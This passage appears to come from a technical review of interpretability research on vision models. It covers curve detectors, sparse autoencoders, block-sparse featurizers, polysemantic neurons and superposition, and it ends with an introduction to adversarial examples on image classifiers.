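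That is the pattern to expect if the network represents two separate curves and the autoencoder had blended them, but it isn't conclusive. A higher penalty changes which descriptions have a low loss, regardless of what the network represents. The double curve feature also shrank without disappearing, and the comparison covers only one neuron at three penalty settings.

Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and presented the results as examples, expecting them to be typical but not trying to show this systematically. Gorton had trained autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would sit in the branch with the most suitable filter size. An appendix added later revises this assumption, because autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 ×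 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the main findings still hold, but the original autoencoders must have missed features that depend on several branches.

### Why the number of curve detectors is arbitrary

If the autoencoder finds extra curve detectors, their total number may depend on the size of its dictionary, because the orientation of a curve varies continuously and a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely.

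The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations for curves of every orientation lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has directions spaced evenly around it. A curve that falls exactly on one of the directions needs 1 unit of activation. A curve halfway between two directions needs some of both, and for directions that are an angle α apart the two amounts add up to

1 / cos(α/2)

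The total is 1.41 with four directions, 1.08 with eight and 1.02 with sixteen. Each doubling slightly lowers the total needed for the description, however many directions there already are.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that autoencoders trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle with more directions, each active less often. They warned that an autoencoder might do this at the expense of learning rarer features.

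The same thing happens in a real language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied feature manifolds, which are continuous curved sets of activations that represent a smoothly varying quantity. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups of autoencoder features in which each feature covered only a small region of a manifold, so the geometry became visible only when the whole group was considered.

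Gorton's new curve detectors show that InceptionV1's activations differ between curves in the gaps and other curves, since an autoencoder could not separate them otherwise. But the number of detectors depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so it would be a mistake to count them as newly discovered parts of the network.

One way round the problem is to treat all the rotated copies as a single feature from the start. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary that takes the activations for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature consists of 32 directions, one for each version, and comparing these directions reveals the feature's symmetry. A curve feature's directions matched only after a full 360° turn, whereas a line feature's also matched after 180°.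 The method grouped features into recognisable families more clearly than an ordinary autoencoder did, but the researcher has to decide in advance which transformations to look for.

### One block for the whole circle

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the autoencoder so that its basic unit is a group of directions, called a block. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research. They call the result a block-sparse featurizer, and it rewrites the activations x as

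x ≈ Σ z₉ D₉

where the sum runs over the blocks, D₉ holds the directions in block g, and z₉ is a list of numbers with one entry for each direction. The featurizer keeps the few blocks whose lists are longest, in the geometric sense, and sets the others to zero. It therefore limits how many blocks are in use but not how the activation varies inside each of them.

A block with two directions at right angles suits a circle well because it can represent an orientation θ as (cos θ, sin θ). This vector has length 1 at every orientation, so the block stays equally active as the curve turns, and the two numbers give the orientation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs at least three directions to cover the same circle because its activations cannot be negative, and a larger dictionary will tend to use more.

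Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a known answer. They made 128 components, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and added them together four at a time. Three versions of the featurizer recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each component, close to the ceiling of 99%. An ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. The test shows that the method works on data made of added manifolds, but it can't show that a network's activations have that form, because Fel and colleagues built the data to fit their assumption.

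They then applied it to InceptionV1, allowing each block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. On the plot where the neurons and Gorton's features appear as separate petals, the block covers the whole circle as one connected region. In this account, the gaps are places on the circle where no neuron's response happens to peak.

### Harmonics in the curve block

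The block does use its spare dimensions. Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through 360° and recorded the block's output, which traced a closed loop in 16-dimensional space. Any such loop is a sum of harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once as the curve makes a full turn, the second twice and the third three times. These three carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together.

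Harmonics can describe any loop, so the second and third might have come from noise or the featurizer. Fel and colleagues tested this by keeping the first harmonic of the input and replacing everything else with random noise of the same total strength. The block's output then had only 0.04% of its variance in each of the higher harmonics, several hundred times less than with the real activations.

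The test rules out noise, but it does not address whether the higher harmonics simply come from the shape of each neuron's response. The 2020 study had already found that this response is a bell-shaped bump, and a narrow bump always contains higher harmonics. For a bump with a standard deviation of σ radians, the share of the k-th harmonic is proportional to exp(−k²σ²). The last row of the table applies this formula to a standard deviation of 20°, and the other rows are measurements by Fel and colleagues.

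| Response to a turning curve | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's activations | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Block's output for a circle plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Bell-shaped bumps, by calculation | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The bell-shaped responses give figures close to the network's own. The 20° value was chosen to fit, but it is plausible because 3b:379 stops responding when a curve is about 45° from its preferred orientation. Ordinary curve detectors would therefore produce most of this pattern by themselves. The harmonics are real, but they are not evidence that the network stores a second or third harmonic separately. Bell-shaped responses would have been a better comparison than noise.

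### An explanation for the echoes

The second harmonic does help to explain the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a. Turning a curve by 180° leaves this harmonic unchanged:

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ

The first harmonic changes sign instead, because cos(θ + 180°) = −cos θ. Consider a neuron that adds the two, with a weight of 1.25 on the second:

r = cos θ + 1.25 cos 2θ

At the neuron's own orientation, θ = 0°, the sum is 2.25. At 90° it is −1.25, which the ReLU sets to zero, and at 180° it is 0.25. The neuron therefore has a strong main response and a weak one at the opposite orientation, as the early curve detectors do.

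If the weight is 0.5 instead of 1.25, the sum at 180° is −0.5, so there is no echo. The response reaches zero at about 69°, compared with 90° for the first harmonic alone, so the second harmonic only makes the neuron more selective. This is how the detectors in mixed3b can contain a good deal of the second harmonic without having echoes.

The arithmetic describes the echoes but does not explain why early layers have so much of the second harmonic. One likely reason is that the network builds its first curve detectors from edge and line detectors, and a line looks the same after half a turn. A later layer can remove the echo through the negative weights between curve detectors of opposite orientation.

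Fel and colleagues cite Olah and colleagues for families of curve neurons that repeat after 180°, and conclude that those neurons read the second harmonic. But the families that repeat after 180° in that article appear to be edge and line detectors, whose symmetry needs no such explanation. Curve detectors need the full 360° to repeat, as Gorton also found. The echoes match the second harmonic better than their example does.

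### Manifolds in a newer vision model

One continuous circle in a 2014 network might be a special case, so Fel and colleagues also examined DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. They trained 288 featurizers, varying the block size, dictionary size and number of active blocks, and calculated how many bits each needed to describe the model's activations to a fixed accuracy.

Blocks save bits because it takes less information to specify which blocks are active than to specify each active direction. There are 28 ways to choose two blocks out of eight, which takes about 5 bits to specify. If each block holds four directions, an ordinary autoencoder has to specify the same eight active directions individually out of 32, which takes about 23 bits because there are about 10.5 million possibilities. However, larger blocks require more numbers to describe each active block. For the version of the featurizer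 used on curves, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many of their available dimensions the blocks used. The average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 available. These figures count the dimensions a concept occupies, which can exceed the number of quantities that vary within it. The orientation of a curve, for example, is one quantity, but representing it as a circle takes two dimensions. The best block size varied between versions of the featurizer, and Fel and colleagues were more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular number.

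Some blocks had a clear meaning. In images of twelve 3D models lit by a moving artificial sun, one block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the shadow it cast, whatever the object was. This makes it more likely that the curve circle is an example of something common in vision models.

### Neurons, features or the manifold

There are now three descriptions of how InceptionV1 represents curves, and all of them fit the data to some extent. It is unclear which one matches the network's computation.

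There is a strong case for using neurons as the units of description, because the network applies the ReLU to each one separately and the weights connect neuron to neuron. The circuit that builds large curves from small ones is also described in terms of neurons. Autoencoder features give a better account of what is present, since they separate the two halves of a double curve detector and identify orientations that have no neuron, but their number is arbitrary. Using a manifold avoids the arbitrary number and makes the gaps unremarkable, but the coordinates within a block are arbitrary too. Fel and colleagues point out that rotating a block's axes changes nothing in the model, so the individual directions have no meaning of their own.

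In Anthropic's July 2024 research updates, Olah suggested two considerations for telling a true multidimensional feature from a collection of simple ones. The first is continuity. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a single continuous feature. Curves clearly meet this condition. The second is whether some set of directions is a particularly natural way to describe the manifold. For curves, the ReLU makes the neurons such a set, so this consideration favours a collection of simple features, while continuity favours a multidimensional one.

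Olah also warned against dismissing the smaller components of a manifold as noise, because they may help the model keep neighbouring points apart. For example, in the curve block, two curves 30° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87 (1 means the same direction) with the first harmonic alone. With the first three harmonics in their measured proportions, and assuming each traces an even circle, the similarity drops to 0.67. Later layers could then distinguish the two curves more easily.

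None of this shows that InceptionV1 uses the manifold as a unit. All the evidence on the curve block comes from recording activations, and Fel and colleagues call their analysis up to that point "purely statistical". They changed activations inside blocks in SDXL, an image generator, and the pretzels and hats it drew changed accordingly, but they report no such experiment on curves.

Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes the kind of experiment that would help. The researchers found a string-like set of activations that seemed to represent a car's position on a hill, and they fitted a smooth curve to it. When they moved the model's activations along that curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill in the model's predicted images.

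InceptionV1 would allow an even more precise test. Olah and colleagues showed that mixed4a contains circle detectors, which combine curves facing the centre, and "evolute" detectors, which combine curves facing away from it. Researchers could show the network a circle and, at each point on the rim, replace the block's output with its output for a curve rotated by 180°. If later layers read orientation from the manifold, the circle detector should respond less and the evolute detector more. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have this effect. Repeating the test with orientations from the gaps would be especially useful because no single neuron represents them.

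For now, researchers can choose the description that suits their purpose. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* concludes that methods based on single directions remain useful as long as researchers keep their limitations in mind. The neurons are still hard to avoid when tracing weights, while the circle is a simpler way to describe the layer's information about curves than any list of detectors.

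### Combing

Combing, one of the 2020 observations, has fared worse than the others. Curve detectors respond more strongly when small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, on the inside or the outside, like the teeth of a comb. The effect shows up clearly in feature visualizations. The group that named it saw it in many models, including ones trained on photographs of places, and in detectors for lines and for other shapes derived from lines. There was also a faint hint of it in biology. When another team searched for images that excite a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that excited it most was a round shape with lines pointing outwards.

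The group offered several possible causes and did not favour any of them:

- Curves in the modern world often have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The response may allow the network to use curve detectors as part of fur detection.
- Perpendicular lines may provide contrast. Curve detectors respond best to a sharp change of orientation between the curve and its surroundings, and a perpendicular line differs more from the curve than a plain background does.
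- Combing may be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors. To tell a single line from a repeating texture, a detector has to be inhibited by parallel lines alongside it. Edge detectors in conv2d1 are already inhibited by perpendicular lines, so a positive response to perpendicular lines may come from reusing them, which would save the network from creating dedicated neurons.

The group's observations count somewhat against the first two explanations. Networks trained on photographs of places also show combing, even though those photographs contain much less fur than ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds. Wheels and clocks can't easily explain why straight-line detectors show combing too. The contrast and side-effect explanations apply to both line and curve detectors, but the group tested neither explanation.

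No explanation appears to have been published since. Gorton's paper and the work on block-sparse featurizers both used plain drawn curves and did not address the question. The 2020 study suggested that editing the curve circuits could remove the effect, which would provide a way to test whether it is useful. If the edited network still detected curves and classified photographs as well as before, combing would probably be a side effect. If it became worse at recognising wheels, clocks or dogs in particular, the perpendicular lines would have been helping it recognise them.

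## Polysemantic neurons: one unit, several unrelated meanings

The curve detectors were a favourable case because each of the ten neurons responds mainly to one kind of thing. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55, deeper in InceptionV1, responds to both cats and cars. When Olah and colleagues optimised images to activate the neuron, they got whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property, such as a texture, to unite them.

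A neuron can have several triggers without being polysemantic if the triggers are related. For example, InceptionV1's dog-head detector responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who called neurons with several kinds of trigger, related or not, "multifaceted".

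Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits. A weight from a neuron that detects only wheels to one that detects only cars is easy to interpret, since wheels are evidence for cars. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight connects 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can interpret one pair separately because all 25 share a single number. Training may have set the weight for just one pair, while other weights in the layer cancel its effect on the remaining 24.

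### A car detector dissolved into dog neurons

The layer mixed4c contains a clean car detector, neuron 4c:447. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, although a better car detector would be the natural next step.

InceptionV1 forms a pure car neuron and then mixes its signal with others. This suggests that a neuron responding to both cars and dogs isn't just a failure of training to separate them, which led Olah and colleagues to call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". They named the arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a later layer can usually distinguish which one caused the activity, and the network has more neurons left for telling dog breeds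 apart.

The spreading is directly visible in the weights, but the explanation for it was a guess based on one circuit. In the June 2020 talk, Olah asked how common polysemantic neurons are, why they form, and whether other features lie hidden across many neurons. He also asked whether polysemantic neurons can be detected without inspecting each neuron, and how to remove them as a barrier to understanding a network. Researchers have made the clearest progress on why they form, and the answers to the other questions partly depend on that.

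### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network can really store more features than it has dimensions. They built networks so small that they knew the features in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

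h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of those directions, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature i.

One such network had five features to store in two dimensions. When no feature was ever zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

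Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so if each direction has length 1, neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The table shows what the network reads out along each direction when only feature 1 is present, at full strength.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Raw reading | With a bias of −0.31 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
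| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | −1.12 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference from features 3 and 4. The bias removes the positive interference from features 2 and 5, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening every direction by about 20% and setting the bias to −0.45 restores that reading to 1. With these values, however, a faint feature at strength 0.5 reads as only 0.28, and any feature below 0.31 reads as 0.

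This works only while features appear one at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their sum points exactly along feature 2's direction, which lies between theirs. With the longer directions, the output is 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for both features that are present. When each feature appears 10% of the time, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs, so the occasional mistake does little harm to the network's performance. When each appears 50% of the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs.

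The ReLU is essential too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the case of two sparse features in a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

The cost to each feature can be expressed as a share of a dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this share the feature's capacity. For directions of length 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps with all the features, including the feature itself. In the pentagon that gives

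1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 0.4

so the five features together use up exactly the two dimensions available.

Two further results fit the car circuit. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks stored them in opposite directions, where a ReLU can separate them. Features that always occurred together were stored at right angles to each other if there was room. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a network short of neurons should tend to make them share.

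The pentagon's individual neurons have no meaning, because rotating the whole figure doesn't change the output. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron represented only one. As the features became rarer, a few neurons began to represent several of the less important ones, and eventually every neuron represented several features. At intermediate sparsity, the network contained both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does. Many of the network's mixed neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones, so they would seem to represent a single feature to anyone who examined only their strongest activations.

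Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons under conditions that plausibly hold for images. It also made the toy networks easier to attack with small changes to the input. These results do not establish that superposition produced neuron 4e:55. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they knew how rare and important their features were only because they had set those properties themselves.

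### Sharing by accident

A network can also develop polysemantic neurons when it has more neurons than features. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental polysemanticity", in which the random starting weights happen to tie two features to the same neuron and training strengthens the tie. If n features are each assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though giving every feature its own neuron would leave 900 unused.

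*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports a trained network whose neurons were polysemantic even though it had fewer features than neurons. The proposed explanation is that there are many more ways to encode a computation in overlapping groups of neurons than in separate ones, so training is more likely to settle on an overlapping code.

Noise may also make neurons polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reviews the hypothesis that dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, encourages a network to keep each feature in several neurons at once. If every feature occupies several neurons, most neurons will hold several features.

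Neurons can also be polysemantic simply because the features are rotated relative to them. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), for example, are at right angles and do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlap between the features' directions, not by what individual neurons respond to. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with neurons, so rotation is a weaker explanation for InceptionV1 than for parts of a network without a ReLU.

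These causes can all operate together, but they should produce different mixtures. A shortage of neurons should lead mostly to sharing between rare features that seldom appear in the same image, while accident should pair features regardless of meaning. Neuron 4e:55 is mixed evidence for a shortage, because cat faces and car fronts seldom appear together but cat faces and cat legs often do. The car circuit is better evidence, because accidents at the start of training would not explain why a network that has a pure car detector then spreads that feature across neurons that also detect other things. Researchers could learn more about which causes are at work by training InceptionV1 at several widths and checking which mixtures disappear as the number of neurons grows.

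Neuroscientists call a related phenomenon mixed selectivity, and they usually explain it by its role in computation rather than storage. Suppose an animal should press a lever when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when both occur. If one neuron responds to the light and another to the tone, no threshold on a weighted sum of their activity gives the right answer. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both occur solves the problem, since light + tone − 2 × both equals 1 for either signal alone and 0 for the two together. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found evidence that brains benefit from such neurons. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task, and activity varied along fewer independent dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes.

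If some neurons in vision models mix meanings for this reason, splitting them into parts with one meaning each would discard something the network uses. It is hard to see how combining cars and dogs would help an image classifier, so this explanation seems a poor fit for the best-known example, though it might fit others.

### How common polysemantic neurons are

Nobody has a reliable figure for the percentage of neurons that are polysemantic, and estimates have differed from the start. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, which would suggest that few neurons really have a single clear meaning. The Circuits group's long study of curve detectors is strong evidence against this view, at least in early layers.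 Elhage and colleagues also describe many of InceptionV1's neurons in those layers as corresponding clearly to features.

Polysemanticity looks worse in later layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. It is hard to agree on what percentage of neurons are polysemantic because somebody has to decide when two things are unrelated, and clock faces and combination locks both have dials.

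Many vision transformers, like language transformers, pass information between layers in a residual stream. No ReLU acts on the individual entries of that vector, so nothing encourages features to align with them, and polysemantic entries are unsurprising. The question of polysemanticity should instead be about the neurons in the transformer's MLP layers.

### Detection without a human

Software can now flag polysemantic neurons by using a second neural network in place of a human judge. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one method. It collects the images that best represent a neuron and turns each into a vector that reflects its content. A clustering program then divides the vectors into two groups and adds up the vectors in each. If the two totals point in similar directions, the neuron probably has one meaning. For neuron 4e:55,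 the groups should be cats and cars, and their totals should point in different directions. In a user study, this similarity score matched people's judgements better than an alternative measure did.

A popular score for autoencoder features works in a similar way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes this "MonoSemanticity score" as the average similarity between images that activate a feature, with more weight given to strongly activating images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score depends strongly on the model used to compare the images. Some image models place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have similar vectors, which inflates every score. The paper proposes a score based on the feature's own activations instead.

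The choice of images introduces another weakness. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when researchers select every image above an activation cutoff, many lie just above it, so a slightly different cutoff can change much of the selection. In the paper's simulation, at the highest activation level tested, a small shift in the cutoff changed the selection almost twice as much as it did under a method that weights images smoothly. Selecting only the few images with the strongest activations avoids this problem, but it misses a neuron's secondary meanings when, as in the toy model, they appear only at lower activations.

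### Features without a neuron of their own

Hidden features do exist. Gorton's autoencoders found curves at orientations where InceptionV1 has no neuron, and the Circuits group had already found another example, the car signal after mixed4c, by following weights. Researchers don't know how many there are, which is more worrying. In a 2023 talk, Olah suggested that the features researchers see in single neurons are the common and important ones, while the rarer ones are in superposition. If so, the gaps in a catalogue of neurons mostly concern what a network does in unusual situations, and Olah warned that unknown behaviour could then appear suddenly.

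Sparse autoencoders give only a rough estimate of how much of a model's activity remains unexplained. In a test on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, a good autoencoder with 2,000 directions reproduced about 90% of the variance in the activations. The other 10% might be noise or a great many faint features, and reconstruction error alone is not enough to determine which.

### Ways to remove the obstacle

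In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to train networks without polysemantic neurons or to "unfold" existing ones into pure features. Elhage and colleagues found the first option easy in toy models, where adding a penalty on hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. They expected removing superposition to hurt large networks substantially, because a network whose features cannot share neurons needs more neurons to perform equally well.

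Some researchers have since tried unfolding in convolutional networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises two such methods. PURE identifies which earlier neurons are responsible each time a polysemantic neuron fires, and uses this to divide the neuron into "virtual" neurons, each with its own supporting circuit. Hesse and colleagues (2025) edit the network itself, replacing one mixed channel with several that each respond to one concept. Both methods rely on the meanings having different causes in earlier layers. They should work for a neuron that combines cats with cars, since different earlier neurons detect whiskers and headlights, but less well when the preceding layer is already highly polysemantic.

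The more popular approach leaves the network unchanged and looks for the feature directions after training. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the toy-model paper with prompting efforts to find them through dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. By 2025, researchers had trained autoencoders on the last layers of several large vision models, and the results were good enough to raise the harder question of whether the model itself uses these features or the autoencoder creates them.

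### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If the features are in the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on vision models including DINOv2. They trained autoencoders that differed only in random seed, matched the directions in their dictionaries one-to-one to maximise similarity, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1. Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the K largest feature activations, scored 0.54, and autoencoders with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. An older method, convex matrix factorisation, scored 0.93 but reproduced only 55% of the variance, compared with 90% for the top-K autoencoder.

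An average score near 0.5 could reflect more than one kind of failure. Fel and colleagues take it to mean that about half the concepts survive a rerun while unrelated ones replace the rest, but every direction might instead have a partner about 57° away. Either way, a researcher who names a feature from one run has little assurance of finding it in the next.

To address this, they allowed only directions that were blends of real activations. They sorted the activations into 32,000 clusters and built each direction as a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction. This "archetypal" autoencoder scored 0.93 for stability and still reproduced 89% of the variance. Its features in DINOv2 included one that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

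The improvement in stability has not held up. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out that every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 and gave an ordinary autoencoder the same initialization. Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity.

| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Share of variance reproduced |
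|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random, different in each run | 0.433 | 57% |
| Archetypal | same cluster centres | 0.243 | 54% |
| Ordinary | same cluster centres | 0.068 | 57% |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable, so the restriction to blends of real activations reduced stability. In a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal runs from different random dictionaries. These runs moved closer together, but after 50 million tokens they were still about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders.

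They also found a fault in the measurement. DINOv2's activations do not centre on zero, so cluster centres have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 merely because they share an offset. Subtracting the mean brings the figure to about zero. The public code for the archetypal autoencoder did not subtract the mean, although the paper described a step that would have done so.

The rebuttal is also narrow, since its vision experiment used only images of rabbits and one set of training options. Still, it shows that the original comparison did not test what it was said to test. It also supports the complaint that started the argument, because a distance of 0.433 corresponds to a similarity of 0.57, close to the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues reported for ordinary autoencoders.

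### Whether the features are the model's own

Even if separate runs agreed, their autoencoders could be making the same mistake. One well-known mistake is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one feature among several directions, as it does with the orientations of a curve. Another is hedging, in which it merges several features into one direction, making the resulting feature polysemantic. Researchers had blamed splitting on dictionaries that are too large. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that both mistakes can also occur in small dictionaries, and that they happen because features often appear together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of images are uncorrelated but appear together in 81% of images.

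A better test compares the dictionary with something the model is known to use. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, and the activation along that direction sets the class's score. Fel and colleagues found the dictionary direction closest to each class direction and averaged the similarities. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.17 whether they had 512 directions or 32,000. Ordinary autoencoders scored at most 0.33 for ResNet50 and 0.29 for a vision transformer. The largest archetypal dictionaries scored between 0.50 and 0.62.

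A good dictionary can still get a low score. A classifier may recognise a rabbit by adding up evidence from ears, paws, fur and other features. If a class direction were an equal sum of 36 features at right angles to one another, its similarity to each would be only 0.17, so even a perfect dictionary of those features would score 0.17. Dictionaries score higher on this test if they contain whole classes, which may not be what anyone wants from a list of features.

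Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, such as different gems, so they knew which objects were present. They then checked, for each object, whether some single direction in the dictionary signalled its presence. Ordinary autoencoders were correct 80% to 83% of the time, no better than much older and simpler methods, while archetypal ones were correct about 95% of the time. The collages drew on sets of 9 to 20 objects. With 20, a detector that never fires is right 80% of the time, so the ordinary autoencoders had learned rather little. The shared starting point may have contributed to the archetypal results, and Brzozowski and Chung left open whether the method has benefits other than stability.

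Collages are also very different from photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* notes that artificial scenes may be too simple to test large autoencoders, and that a more realistic set of altered bird images was made for a different type of model. When the correct features aren't known, researchers judge autoencoders by whether their features look coherent and reconstruct the activations well. These measures call for caution. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If the same holds for vision models, many encouraging scores are weak evidence of what the autoencoders learned in training.

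Intervention tests are harder to pass by accident. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how the image models CLIP and DINO recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" from a face and flames. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. They traced which features led to the answer and then intervened on them. The results indicated that concrete features such as fire contributed to recognising the abstract idea, which is evidence that the models use these features or something close to them.

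Even so, polysemantic features remained. Ding and colleagues named each feature by checking which labelled concepts went with its activity, and considered only concepts present in the image. A feature that responded to both "red" and "circle" would therefore be named "red" whenever the image contained no circle. This is a sensible way to label a diagram of one image, but the feature still responds to both concepts.

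InceptionV1 could provide a test on a natural image model where part of the answer is already known. In layer mixed4c, neuron 4c:447 responds only to cars, and its signal is spread across many dog neurons in the next layer, mixed4d. An autoencoder trained on mixed4d without any information about cars should find a direction that gets most of its input from 4c:447. It should find the same direction with a different random seed, and removing that direction should impair the recognition of cars but not dogs. Gorton's study covered only the five early layers, which come before the car circuit.

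## Adversarial examples and the features behind them

An autoencoder could separate cars from dogs in mixed4d and still miss much of what the classifier relies on, if the classifier also uses patterns too faint for people to see. Adversarial examples are the main reason to suspect that it uses such patterns. These are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them.

To make one, an attacker takes an image x with the correct label y and searches for the small change δ that most increases the network's loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

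max L(x + δ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises L(x + δ, t) instead. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes how each pixel affects the loss, moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack, scales the total change back to ε if it exceeds that limit, and repeats.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and they limited the length of the perturbation δ to 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero.

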